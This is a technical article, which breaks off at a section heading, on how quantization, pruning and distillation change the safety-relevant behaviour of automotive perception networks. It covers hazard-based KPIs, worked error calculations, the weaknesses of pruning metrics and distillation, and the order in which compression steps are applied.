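# How quantization, pruning and distillation affect the robustness and safety of automotive perception networks

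## Why perception networks are compressed and what safety KPIs measure

A perception network is a deep neural network that uses data from a car's cameras, lidar (laser ranging) or radar to detect objects and lanes or label pixels. Planning software uses that output to decide whether to steer, brake or carry on. Developers usually train these networks on data-centre machines and then compress them, because the car's computer has less memory and power and must produce results on time. A compressed network can match the original's average accuracy on a test set and still do worse in fog, at night or with a pedestrian just ahead. Engineers therefore track safety KPIs (key performance indicators), which are measurements with limits tied to particular hazards.

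### From shutter to brake

Engineers at Sony Honda Mobility and Honda timed this chain on a production driving computer (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026, *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*). The cameras deliver a frame every 33 ms, and the computer starts a new processing cycle every 100 ms. A first network stage extracts features from each camera image, and a second fuses them with lidar and radar data into a top-down map of the scene. Further software tracks objects and lanes, merges in traffic signs from another chip and passes the result to a neural planner, which outputs a path for the next five seconds. The time from shutter to planner output averaged 296 ms, within a budget of 350 ms. The motion controller that works the brakes then adds further delay.

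At 40 mph (64 km/h), a car travels about 1.79 m every 100 ms (He and Shi, 2025, *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*). A car with the Sony Honda chain would therefore travel 5.3 m before the brakes receive a command.

In simulation, driving can become dangerous abruptly as delay increases. The driving networks in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) completed more than 91% of routes with up to 100 ms of added delay. At 200 ms they completed at most 8.35%, and collision rates reached 83 to 100%. In *SWIFT* (2026), the driving score fell more gradually, from 75.62 with a delay of 100 ms to 50.24 at 500 ms and 11.32 at one second. The tolerable delay therefore depends on the system around the network. Neither result shows that a 296 ms chain is unsafe, since the simulated car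 in *SWIFT* held its old throttle and steering until the next command arrived, while Sony Honda's controller has a five-second path to follow.

Compression can shorten only the network's own share of the delay. On a test vehicle running the open-source Autoware software, He and Shi measured a delay of 522 ms from perception to decision. Moving data between programs took 369 ms of that, which pruning would not have reduced.

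In other cases, the network is the bottleneck. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) presents a public benchmark for car computers and reports how long its reference networks take on a data-centre GPU. For a single 3840×2160 image, the object detector SSD took 592 ms and the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ took 1,728 ms. Both times exceed Sony Honda's budget for the whole chain. Car chips range from 5 to 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), and the rate depends heavily on the number format. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists 254 TOPS for the Orin chip with 8-bit integers (INT8) and 5.2 with 32-bit floating point (FP32). These are peak rates, and the INT8 figure includes a separate accelerator, so a fiftyfold speedup is unlikely, but the gap explains why engineers turn to lower precision early.

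Memory is also a limit, more because of intermediate results than weights. The 45 million weights of BEVFormer-tiny, a 3D detector in the same benchmark, take 180 MB in FP32, while each main chip in the Sony Honda computer has 24 GB, which more than 50 software components share. A layer that produces 64 feature maps at half the resolution of a 3840×2160 image needs about 530 MB to store them in FP32. Orin moves at most 200 GB per second, so writing those maps to memory and reading them back takes over 5 ms. INT8 cuts that time to a quarter.

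Heat is another reason to compress perception networks, since lower power draw produces less of it. NVIDIA rates its newer Thor developer kit at 350 W. Perception often shares its chip with infotainment and update software, and when the chip gets hot, a governor slows the clock for all of them, according to the survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026). A network that meets its deadline on a cool test bench may therefore miss it in a hot car. How often this happens is less clear. According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a vision network on a mobile robot may start near 30 frames per second and settle much lower. But *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) cites a test at a 40 °C setpoint in which a Jetson AGX Orin board throttled under an artificial stress load but not with a YOLOv8 detector, which drew about half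 the power.

### How engineers shrink a network

Quantization means storing and computing a network's numbers with fewer bits. With 8-bit integers (INT8), each number can take 256 values. In post-training quantization (PTQ), engineers run a small calibration set through a finished network to see how large the values get, and set the number ranges accordingly. If that set holds only daylight images, the ranges may fit night scenes badly. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it. *Model Compression Techniques for Scalable Deployment of Generative AI in Automotive Systems* (Thirunavukkarasu, Helms et al., 2026) relays guidance that PTQ is usually enough at 8 bits and that QAT becomes necessary below that.

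Pruning removes parts of the network. Unstructured pruning deletes single weights and leaves zeros scattered through the layers, which makes the network faster only on hardware or software built to skip them. Structured pruning deletes whole filters or channels, leaving a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on most chips. Engineers choose what to remove first with a ranking metric, such as the simple one of weight size. Ranking raises a safety concern because a filter that responds mainly to wheelchairs contributes little on average data, so a metric based on such data may rank it as dispensable.

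In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs or internal features of a larger teacher network. An output such as "70% pedestrian, 25% cyclist" gives the student more information than a single label, because it also shows that the two classes look alike. But the student learns to imitate the teacher only on the training images, so the two networks may disagree in conditions those images don't include, such as a snowstorm.

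Fine-tuning is further training after a compression step to recover lost performance. It changes the weights again, so test results from before fine-tuning no longer apply to the network deployed in the vehicle.

Engineers repeat these steps, compressing the network a little, fine-tuning it and testing it each time, until it fits the target hardware or its accuracy falls too far. The test usually measures average accuracy. Shojaei and colleagues accept a quantized driving network that keeps 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's accuracy, depending on the network. They set these limits partly by what was feasible. Published mixed 8-bit and 16-bit versions of BEVFormer and of the end-to-end driving network UniAD kept between 99% and 99.9%, so the benchmark requires 99% for both. Every round needs a comparison with the uncompressed reference model, because a team that accepts 99% of the *previous*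 version's accuracy in each of five rounds can end up at 95% of the original.

### What mAP leaves out

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual summary score for object detectors. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it shares enough area with the true box, commonly at least 50% or 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The miss rate is one minus recall. Raising the confidence score a box needs to be kept generally raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision for one class is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean over classes.

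Mean average precision (mAP) gives every pedestrian the same weight, whether 8 m or 80 m away. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 300 of them within braking distance. The reference model misses 6 of those 300 and the compressed network misses 36, while detection of the other pedestrians is unchanged. The miss rate within braking distance rises from 2% to 12%, but recall over all pedestrians drops by only 0.3 percentage points. If mAP is averaged over ten classes, it might change by a few hundredths of a point.

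*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that the overlap rule also treats many localization errors alike, including those where a box fails to cover the side of an obstacle that faces the car. The rule ignores time as well. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, argues that a late prediction can do the same harm as a false one.

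*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that weights each missed object by how soon a collision could happen and how badly it would injure someone. In one simulated scene, a car approaching an intersection fails to detect the vehicle about to hit it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The example is fair, but the paper uses a statistical sensor model instead of a real network, draws its test scenes from staged accidents, and gives the worst miss sixteen times the normal weight. It also reports that ordinary scores and safety scores agree in most scenarios. A fall in mAP after compression is therefore still a reason for concern, but an unchanged mAP is weak evidence of safety.

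Mean average precision (mAP) uses confidence scores only to rank a detector's boxes. If compression lowers every score by a fifth, mAP stays the same. But the car acts only on boxes above a fixed threshold, so it now misses some pedestrians whose boxes scored above that threshold before compression.

### KPIs tied to hazards

A useful KPI starts from the hazard. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop. The 5.3 m from the Sony Honda chain brings the total to about 25 m, so the car may hit a pedestrian it first detects at a shorter distance. The KPI is then the pedestrian miss rate within 25 m, which engineers should report separately from the rate at 50 or 80 m. They should also count runs of consecutive misses, because with a 100 ms cycle, one missed frame delays detection by a tenth of a second and ten in a row delay it by a full second.

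Lane position error is the sideways distance in metres between the detected lane and the real one. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so the limit on this error can be based on physical clearance. Gamerdinger and colleagues derive their threshold from lane and vehicle width in this way and penalize an error more if it leads into oncoming traffic. However, they use the mean deviation, which can hide a large error on one bend in a long straight road, so the maximum should be reported too.

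False braking triggers are phantom objects that appear in the car's path and last long enough to set off the brakes. Engineers can count them per hour or per thousand kilometres. A team needs both this count and the miss rate, measured at the same confidence threshold, because the easiest way to reduce the miss rate after compression is to lower the threshold, which also lets more phantoms through.

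Worst-case latency is hard to establish. Shojaei and colleagues use the 99.9th percentile, the time within which 999 of 1,000 frames finish. At ten frames per second, that allows one slower frame every 100 seconds. Saito and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 15 ms, but they measured latency in stationary and defined scenarios and give no strict upper bound. Processing could take longer on crowded streets, where there are more objects.

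### Four properties called robustness

Engineers measure these KPIs on clean data and again under disturbance. The word "robustness" is ambiguous here because it has several meanings. Corruption robustness is how well performance holds under natural disturbances such as noise, blur, fog or snow. Adversarial robustness is how well it holds under small input changes designed to cause errors, such as a printed patch that makes a detector overlook a stop sign. Abrecht and colleagues note that training against attacks may reduce robustness to some corruptions.

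Calibration is the match between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Networks tend to be poorly calibrated to begin with, and calibration gets worse on data unlike the training set. Hardware fault tolerance is the ability to keep working despite faults such as a flipped bit in the memory that holds the weights, which can cause errors even on a clear image. A result for one of these four properties reveals little about the other three, so a claim that a compressed network "remains robust" needs to name the disturbance.

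### Malfunction or insufficiency

The car industry divides the risks between two standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctions such as a flipped bit or a crashed process. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when everything works as built but the perception is not good enough. Abrecht and colleagues describe SOTIF hazards as a chain in which a triggering condition, such as fog, exposes a weakness in the network, the output is wrong, and the car may then behave dangerously. A pruned network that overlooks pedestrians in fog therefore falls under ISO 21448. If a conversion tool writes a wrong scaling factor into the quantized network, that is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. Engineers often call the measures for both standards "functional safety KPIs", which becomes a problem if a team passes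 memory-fault injection tests and concludes that its network is also safe in fog.

### How the 2026 DLR survey frames the field

The most recent overview of compression for cars is a survey by Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the suppliers Valeo, ZF and Aptiv. It focuses on generative AI, such as language models for the cabin, and covers perception secondarily. They treat pruning, quantization and low-rank decomposition (splitting a layer into smaller ones) as the core methods and classify distillation as a deployment strategy. They consider INT8 quantization perhaps the most direct way to get a model into a vehicle. They find that combining methods usually works best, though the right order of steps remains an open question.

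They warn that compression can change behavior on rare inputs in ways that average accuracy does not reveal, and they name pedestrians and cyclists in unusual poses and bad weather as likely cases. They call efficient methods for validating compressed models "essential but largely unaddressed". The warning is plausible, but they cite no experiment for it. Yet they expect a method that discards redundant image regions to have negligible impact on detection accuracy in driving scenes. The figures they give for it (45.3% more throughput with 0.4% less accuracy) come from DeiT-S, an image classifier. In a driving scene, such a method could discard a distant pedestrian who occupies a very small part of a region that looks like redundant road.

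The other gap identified in the survey is the lack of a common benchmark. Most published results use general datasets such as ImageNet and COCO. The survey instead recommends measuring latency on representative vehicle chips, energy per inference, accuracy on safety-critical inputs, and robustness to unfamiliar inputs. MLPerf Automotive already supplies standardized latency tests on driving tasks, but its accuracy check is an overall score relative to the reference model. A network could pass it with the 12% pedestrian miss rate from the example above.

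## What the mathematics of quantization, pruning and distillation predicts

The arithmetic of the three methods gives reasons to expect the changes on rare inputs that the DLR survey warned of. It also suggests which inputs are most at risk, so a team can collect such images for testing before compressing the network.

### Rounding and clipping

To quantize a number x, a chip needs a scale s (the distance between neighbouring values it can represent), a zero-point z (the integer that stands for zero) and a bit width b. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define the stored integer q, and the value x̂ that the network then computes with, as

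q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

x̂ = s · (q − z)

The clamp function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 2ᵇ − 1 with 2ᵇ − 1. For weights, engineers usually set z to 0 and use signed integers, because a nonzero z adds a calculation that the chip must repeat for every input.

Quantization causes rounding and clipping errors. Rounding changes a number inside the range by at most half a step, s/2. Clipping replaces a number outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and the resulting error has no upper limit. A larger scale reduces clipping but makes rounding coarser.

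A common choice of scale for b-bit weights is the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the scale is 1/127 for INT8 and 1/7 for INT4, and the largest rounding errors are about 0.004 and 0.07. Adding a single outlier weight of 8 increases the INT8 scale to 8/127 and the largest error for the other weights to about 0.03. In INT4, the same outlier causes every weight with an absolute value below about 0.57 to round to zero.

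Engineers can instead clip the outlier by ending the range at 1. This changes the outlier by 7 but keeps the steps fine for all the other weights. Whether clipping lowers the total squared error depends on the bit width. If the other weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, it does so in INT8 layers with more than about 150,000 weights and in INT4 layers with more than about 400. Nagel and colleagues saw the same pattern in the activations (the intermediate values that layers pass on) of the image classifier ResNet-18. With 8-bit activations, accuracy was 69.6% whether the range covered all values or was chosen to minimize squared error. With 4-bit activations, covering all values gave 18.8% and minimizing squared error gave 31.4%.

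Engineers know the range of the weights exactly, but the range of the activations depends on the image. PTQ estimates it from the calibration set. Judging by average accuracy, Nagel and colleagues consider 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images usually sufficient. Suppose a channel stays between 0 and 6 on the calibration images. In INT8 its rounding error is at most 0.012. If oncoming headlights then push the channel to 9, the chip stores 6, and the error of 3 is about 250 times the largest rounding error. Software can avoid this by computing a new range for every image, which takes extra time. Static quantization, described in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), keeps the ranges fixed while the network runs.

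Errors in the weights can also shift a layer's average output. If ΔW is the error in the weights and E[x] the average input, the shift is ΔW · E[x]. Nagel and colleagues subtract this shift, and on MobileNetV2, a small classifier for phones, that step alone raised INT8 accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%. But the correction is calculated from the average input on calibration or training images. In fog the average input is different, so by the same formula part of the shift comes back, though Nagel and colleagues did not test this.

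### One scale or many

Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for all the weights in a layer, and per-channel quantization uses one for each output channel. If the weights of one channel reach 8 while those of another stay below 0.03, a shared INT8 scale rounds every weight in the second channel to zero.

That explains MobileNetV2's 0.12% accuracy, about the rate of random guessing. With per-channel scales, the same network reached 70.65%, against 71.72% for the FP32 model. The object detector EfficientDet-D1 had an mAP of 40.08 in FP32. With 4-bit weights, this fell to 0.31 with per-tensor scales and 35.08 with per-channel scales. The fall to 0.31 is no safety risk, since any test would reveal it. With 8-bit weights and per-channel scales, the detector scored 38.67, a loss of 1.4 points, which is small enough for a team to accept without checking which objects it came from.

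If the chip supports only per-tensor scales, engineers can even out the channels' weight ranges before quantizing. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. An engineer can therefore divide a channel's weights in one layer by a positive factor and multiply the corresponding weights in the next layer by the same factor without changing the network's output. This brought INT8 MobileNetV2 back to 69.91% accuracy. According to *A2Q* (2023), standard practice is to use per-channel scales for weights and per-tensor scales for activations. With per-channel activation scales, the chip would have to rescale its running sums for each input channel.

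### Choosing the rounding after training or during it

In PTQ, rounding each weight to the nearest step ignores how errors add up within a layer. AdaRound instead rounds each weight up or down, picking the combination that changes the layer's output least on the calibration images. Nagel and colleagues report that ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights reached 23.99% accuracy with nearest rounding and 68.60% with AdaRound. The choice of calibration images matters more with AdaRound, since they influence the weights as well as the activation ranges.

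Rounding is a step function with zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent would stall during quantization-aware training (QAT) if it used the true slope. QAT usually avoids this with the straight-through estimator, which treats the slope as 1 inside the quantization range and 0 outside it. With 4-bit weights and activations, ResNet-18 reached 68.3% accuracy after QAT, against 69.7% in FP32. Training moves the weights to values where rounding does little harm on the training images, but it does not protect against rounding errors in conditions missing from those images.

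### Floating-point formats with fewer bits

Floating-point formats such as FP16 and FP8 store a sign, an exponent and a mantissa (the leading digits). The gaps between the values they can represent grow with the size of the number, so the rounding error is roughly proportional to the number. In INT8 and INT4, the gaps are all the same size. The table gives the largest rounding error for weights between −1 and 1. The FP8 row is for the common version with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

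| Format | Weights in [−1, 1] only | With one outlier of 8 in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| FP8 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| INT8 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| INT4 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

Without outliers, INT8 is more accurate than FP8 for weights above about 0.12. FP8 is more accurate for weights below about 0.06, and an outlier does not affect its accuracy as long as FP8 can represent the outlier. The same holds for activations. A distant pedestrian in fog may produce weak activations, which FP8 keeps within about 6% of their value but a coarse INT8 scale can round to zero.

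### How a ranking metric can discard the wrong filter

The simplest way to prune single weights is to remove those with the smallest magnitude first. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) ranks whole filters by their L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of their weights. Filters with small norms tend to produce weak activations. But *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) points out that in some layers all the norms are close together, or even the smallest norm is large, so the filters with the lowest norms still contribute significantly.

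Taylor metrics estimate how much removing a weight would change the loss, the training measure of error. If the gradient g is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w, setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly g · w. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, score each weight by (g · w)² and add up the scores within a filter. On ImageNet networks, they found a correlation above 93% between these scores and the change in loss from actually removing filters.

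*HRank* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2020) prunes filters according to the rank of their outputs. For each image, a filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers. The map's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others, so a map with the same nonzero value everywhere has rank 1. *HRank* averages each filter's rank over 500 images and removes the filters with the lowest averages, on the grounds that low-rank maps contain less information.

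These metrics can rank filters differently by importance. In a simplified example where each filter is a single weight, filter A has weight 0.9 and a gradient of 0.01 on every image. Filter B has weight 0.2, and its gradient is 0.5 on the 1% of images that show pedestrians at night and 0 on all others.

| Metric | Filter A | Filter B | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.9 | 0.2 | B |
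| Mean absolute value of weight × gradient | 0.009 | 0.001 | B |
| Square of the mean of weight × gradient | 0.000081 | 0.000001 | B |
| Mean of the squares of weight × gradient | 0.000081 | 0.0001 | A |

On a night image with a pedestrian, removing B changes the loss by about 0.1, roughly eleven times as much as removing A (about 0.009). Yet pruning by three of the four metrics removes B. Squaring before averaging gives large values more weight, so it dilutes rare images less than averaging first does.

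Published methods differ on this point. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) notes that people often average over the data before taking the absolute value. Molchanov and colleagues average the gradient over a batch of images, 256 of them on ImageNet, and then square it. If 1% of the images show night pedestrians, such a batch contains two or three of them, and B's expected score is almost 60 times lower than A's. In *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) square the gradient for each image and then average, which keeps B. They justify this order by noting that the average gradient in a fully trained network is close to zero, because otherwise training would still be changing the weights. Squaring the average would then give both A and B scores near zero.

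Even the mean of the squares keeps B by only a small margin. If night pedestrians appeared in 0.5% of the images instead of 1%, B's score would fall to 0.00005 and all four metrics would remove it. If they appeared in 10%, all the metrics except weight magnitude would keep it. The mix of images used for scoring can therefore matter as much as the formula.

HRank probably has the same weakness. If B's feature map is all zeros on 99% of images, its average rank is close to zero, since a distant pedestrian who fills three columns of the map adds at most three to the rank for that image. Lin and colleagues found that a filter's average rank hardly changes from one batch of images to the next, but they showed this on random batches from a general image set. If B responds to night pedestrians in 1% of images, a batch of 128 would contain about one.

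*Compressing Multi-Task Model for Autonomous Driving via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Their driving network detects objects, drivable area and lane lines. They score every channel separately for each task and protect those that are important for at least one task. A team could treat "pedestrians at night" as a separate task in the same way, though Wang and colleagues do not.

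All these scores also rate each filter separately. If two filters do the same job, both get low scores because the network can do without either one, but removing both loses the function. Molchanov and colleagues saw a filter's contribution change as pruning went on, so they usually remove only about 2% of the original filters in each round and then rescore the rest.

### What a student copies from its teacher

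A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Distillation usually divides the scores by a temperature T first:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With scores of 4 for pedestrian, 3 for cyclist and 0 for background, the probabilities at T = 1 are 72%, 27% and 1%. At T = 4 they are 47%, 36% and 17%, so the student sees more of how the teacher ranks the less likely classes. The usual loss combines the true label with the teacher's output:

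L = (1 − α) · CE(label, student at T = 1) + α · T² · KL(teacher at T, student at T)

CE (cross-entropy) and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. The mixing weight α sets the teacher's influence, and T² offsets the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Theis and colleagues, for example, gave the teacher a weight of 0.9 and the human data 0.1.

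The teacher's part of the loss contains no label, so it pulls the student toward the teacher's answer whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the teacher gives a pedestrian at night a probability of only 20%. With α = 0.9 and T = 1, the loss is lowest when the student gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, so the student learns to overlook the pedestrian even though the label is correct. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) traces the copying of errors to the gradients from the teacher's part of the loss and finds that weaker teachers pass on disproportionately more errors. A higher temperature usually reduces the copying but does not always end it. The paper does not claim that the effect is unavoidable, but it recommends that engineers examine a teacher's typical errors before distilling a model for safety-critical use.

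Feature-level distillation compares internal values instead of final outputs. Wang and colleagues add the following term to the ordinary losses of the three driving tasks:

β · (average over the chosen layers of the mean squared difference between student and teacher features)

Small learned projections first bring the teacher's and student's features to the same number of channels. Matching features this way works for tasks with very different outputs, but the average difference gives every position in the image equal weight. If a pedestrian covers 8 cells of an 80 × 45 feature map, those cells are only 0.2% of the positions averaged, so a student can match the teacher very well on this measure and still miss the pedestrian.

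Robustness can pass from teacher to student by the same route. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses the simplest case, linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The student inherits the teacher's precision on the patterns it learns, and can filter out some of the teacher's noise in the weaker patterns. But what the teacher cannot represent limits the student. A teacher that handles fog well can therefore help, while one that cannot detect some kind of obstacle can hold back a student that would have learned to detect it from labels.

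Distilling from a robust teacher can still produce a student that is not robust. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares two robust teachers in a simplified model, one of which uses an additional robust feature that the small student cannot represent. That teacher's supervision on images that depend on this feature makes distillation fail, although the teacher itself has no defect. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also finds, in experiments, that some of the most robust teachers produce poorly robust students. It finds no consistent trend by teacher architecture, so a difference in size cannot fully explain the result. The two papers' findings are consistent if the student's robustness depends on which features the teacher relies on. Both papers study adversarial robustness, and whether the same holds for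 fog is an open question.

A student may also inherit shortcuts from its teacher, such as associating pedestrians with crossings. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested teachers trained to avoid such misleading associations and found that the students were more biased than their teachers, and that larger teachers did not consistently help.

Finally, the distillation loss is computed only on the training images. Suppose a student's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is nonzero only at night. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so if all the distillation images show daylight, w₂ keeps its starting value, however good the teacher is at night. Making the student by pruning the teacher helps, because w₂ then starts at the teacher's value. In a deep network, though, mostly the same weights process day and night images, so daylight training can still disturb the network's output at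 night. To prevent this, engineers can add unlabelled night and fog images for the teacher to label, provided that it labels them correctly.

### Why fog can turn a harmless error into a miss

The margin is the gap between the highest and the second-highest score. Compression changes every score a little. If no score changes by more than half the margin, the decision stays the same. If the top two scores move toward each other by more than the margin in total, the decision changes.

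Suppose that in clear weather a network gives a pedestrian a score of 6.0 for "pedestrian" and 2.0 for "background". Compression lowers the pedestrian score by 0.25 and raises the background score by 0.15, so the scores become 5.75 and 2.15 and the network still detects the pedestrian. In fog, the uncompressed network's scores are 3.1 and 2.8. The same error changes them to 2.85 and 2.95, and the compressed network classifies the pedestrian as background. The same argument applies to a detector that keeps boxes above a fixed confidence, except that the margin is the distance to that threshold.

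This also explains how average accuracy can hide the damage. For example, a test set might have 9,500 clear images and 500 foggy ones, and compression might introduce an error that can flip any decision with a margin below 0.4. If 1% of the clear images and 20% of the foggy ones have margins that small, at most 95 clear decisions and 100 foggy ones can flip. Overall accuracy then falls by less than 2 percentage points, while accuracy in fog may fall by 20. The actual loss is usually smaller, because some flips turn a wrong decision into a right one.

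Compression error may grow in bad conditions. Rounding error stays the same size when fog weakens the activations, so it becomes larger relative to them. Glare can push activations outside the quantization range, and pruning may remove a filter that the network needs only at night. Accuracy also depends on how engineers quantize the last layer. Nagel and colleagues raised ResNet-18's accuracy with 4-bit activations from 31.4% to 59.1% by choosing that layer's range to preserve the class probabilities instead of minimizing squared error over all scores.

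The argument depends on fog shrinking margins. A network can also be confidently wrong in fog, and then compression changes little because the reference model already misses the pedestrian. Engineers can check whether fog shrinks margins before compression by comparing the reference model's margins on foggy and clear images. After compression, they can measure how much the scores moved.

### The case that compression helps

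A network with more weights than it needs can fit accidental details of its training images, such as the look of one camera. Pruning removes some of that capacity, so the remaining network may depend more on patterns that also hold elsewhere, an effect called regularization. Molchanov and colleagues note that trained networks contain filters whose removal lowers the loss. Theis and colleagues pruned networks that predict where people look in a picture, and even heavily pruned ones did as well as or better than the large original on a different dataset. But these networks also used a smaller architecture and were trained by distillation, so pruning may not explain the result.

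Rounding in quantization can be modeled as noise during training. If random errors with variance σ² disturb the weights, the average loss rises by roughly ½σ² times the total curvature of the loss. Training under such noise therefore favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights matter little. A rounding error spread evenly over one step of size s has a variance of s²/12. With weights between −1 and 1, the INT4 step is 18 times the INT8 step, so the variance, and with it the pressure toward flat regions, is about 330 times greater. Any benefit should therefore appear mainly in QAT at low precision, where rounding also does the most damage. PTQ has no training phase in which the noise could have this effect. InceptionV3, another classifier, gained 0.28 points from INT8 PTQ in tests by Nagel and colleagues, but a few predictions near the decision boundary that happened to flip to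 the correct class could account for that.

By contrast, *Neural Network Compression* (Shen, 2023), by NVIDIA engineers, states that pruning reduces performance on data unlike the training set, including corrupted images. It proposes steering the network toward flat regions of the loss landscape before and after pruning, which suggests that pruning alone does not provide enough flatness.

Both sides may be right about different filters. Removing a filter that fits accidental details helps, while removing filter B from the example above hurts. Both filters contribute little on average, so a metric based on averages cannot distinguish them. A pruned network could therefore get better on most new data but worse at detecting pedestrians at night.

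### Whether to prune or quantize first

Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* that, for the simplest methods, pruning before quantizing keeps the combined error no larger than the sum of the two separate errors. These methods are pruning by magnitude and quantization with a scale set by the largest value. Pruning first leaves the largest weight in place, so the scale stays the same. If engineers quantize first, rounding can make two different weights equal, and pruning may then remove the larger one. For example, in INT4 with a largest weight of 1, both 0.30 and 0.35 become 0.29.

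The bound on the extra error from quantizing before pruning depends on the quantization step size. When pruning removes two of every four weights, the bound is about 0.07 per weight in INT4 and 0.004 in INT8. The proof shows that quantizing first can add error, but not that it does so in every layer or that it must reduce accuracy. Harma and colleagues also show that errors can compound when a layer multiplies compressed weights by quantized activations, even when pruning comes first.

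A 2026 analysis reaches a different rule. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, argue that the weaker compression should come first and the stronger one last. They call the method that costs more performance on its own the stronger one. The advantage of an order is

A(f₁ → f₂) = M(f₁ first, then f₂) − M(f₂ first, then f₁)

where M is a performance score such as accuracy. Their hypothesis is that this advantage grows as f₂ becomes stronger relative to f₁.

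The order of pruning and quantization matters only for the parts of the network that one order prunes and the other only quantizes, because all other parts end up with the same error either way. Light quantization barely changes the weights, so pruning afterward still selects nearly the right parts. Heavy quantization distorts that selection, so pruning first is better. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of pruning, the advantage of quantizing first never shrinks as quantization gets milder. This result requires pruning to remove units at least as large as the groups that share a quantization scale. Otherwise, pruning changes the values within a quantized group, which adds error.

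The predicted trend appeared in all the language models tested and in both image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Base. The order of pruning and quantization mattered more in the image classifiers. In a language model with 5% of its weights pruned, the order made almost no difference at 8 bits. At 4 bits, quantizing first gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) about 50 points worse than pruning first.

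The proof does not fully establish the rule, because it shows that the advantage rises but not where it changes from negative to positive. Kim and colleagues say that they cannot yet predict which order will work better in a given case. They assume that errors in one layer do not affect those in another and that performance falls in proportion to the total squared error. They list as exceptions very strong compression that ruins the network, full retraining afterwards, and some cases in which engineers prune more. The retraining exception matters most for cars, because teams normally fine-tune after each step.

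The choice of performance score may matter even more. If pruning removes filters like B, it can be the weaker method by average accuracy but the stronger one by pedestrian miss rate at night. The rule then gives opposite orders for the two scores, so teams that use it should measure each method's strength on their safety KPIs.

### Why no formula yields a miss rate

Most of these calculations cover one layer, but a perception network has dozens. *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) describes how the noise from one layer affects the next and builds up toward the output. If every layer could enlarge an error by a factor of 1.3, fifty layers could enlarge it by a factor of about 500,000. Real errors partly cancel and grow much less, but a guarantee must cover the worst case, and a bound that large is useless for checking a margin of 0.3.

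The formulas also need facts about the road that no network contains, such as how often pedestrians appear at night or how much a given fog shrinks the margins. Engineers have to run a compressed network on images of pedestrians within 25 m in fog to find out how many it misses.

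## Tests of compressed image classifiers under noise, blur and weather

Researchers have done much of this testing on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Training a classifier takes little compute, so a small team can compress the same network in dozens of ways. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. A corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, applies 15 artificial disturbances to the 10,000 test images, each at five levels of severity. The disturbances include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as JPEG artefacts. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, also have corrupted versions.

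### The same accuracy with different errors

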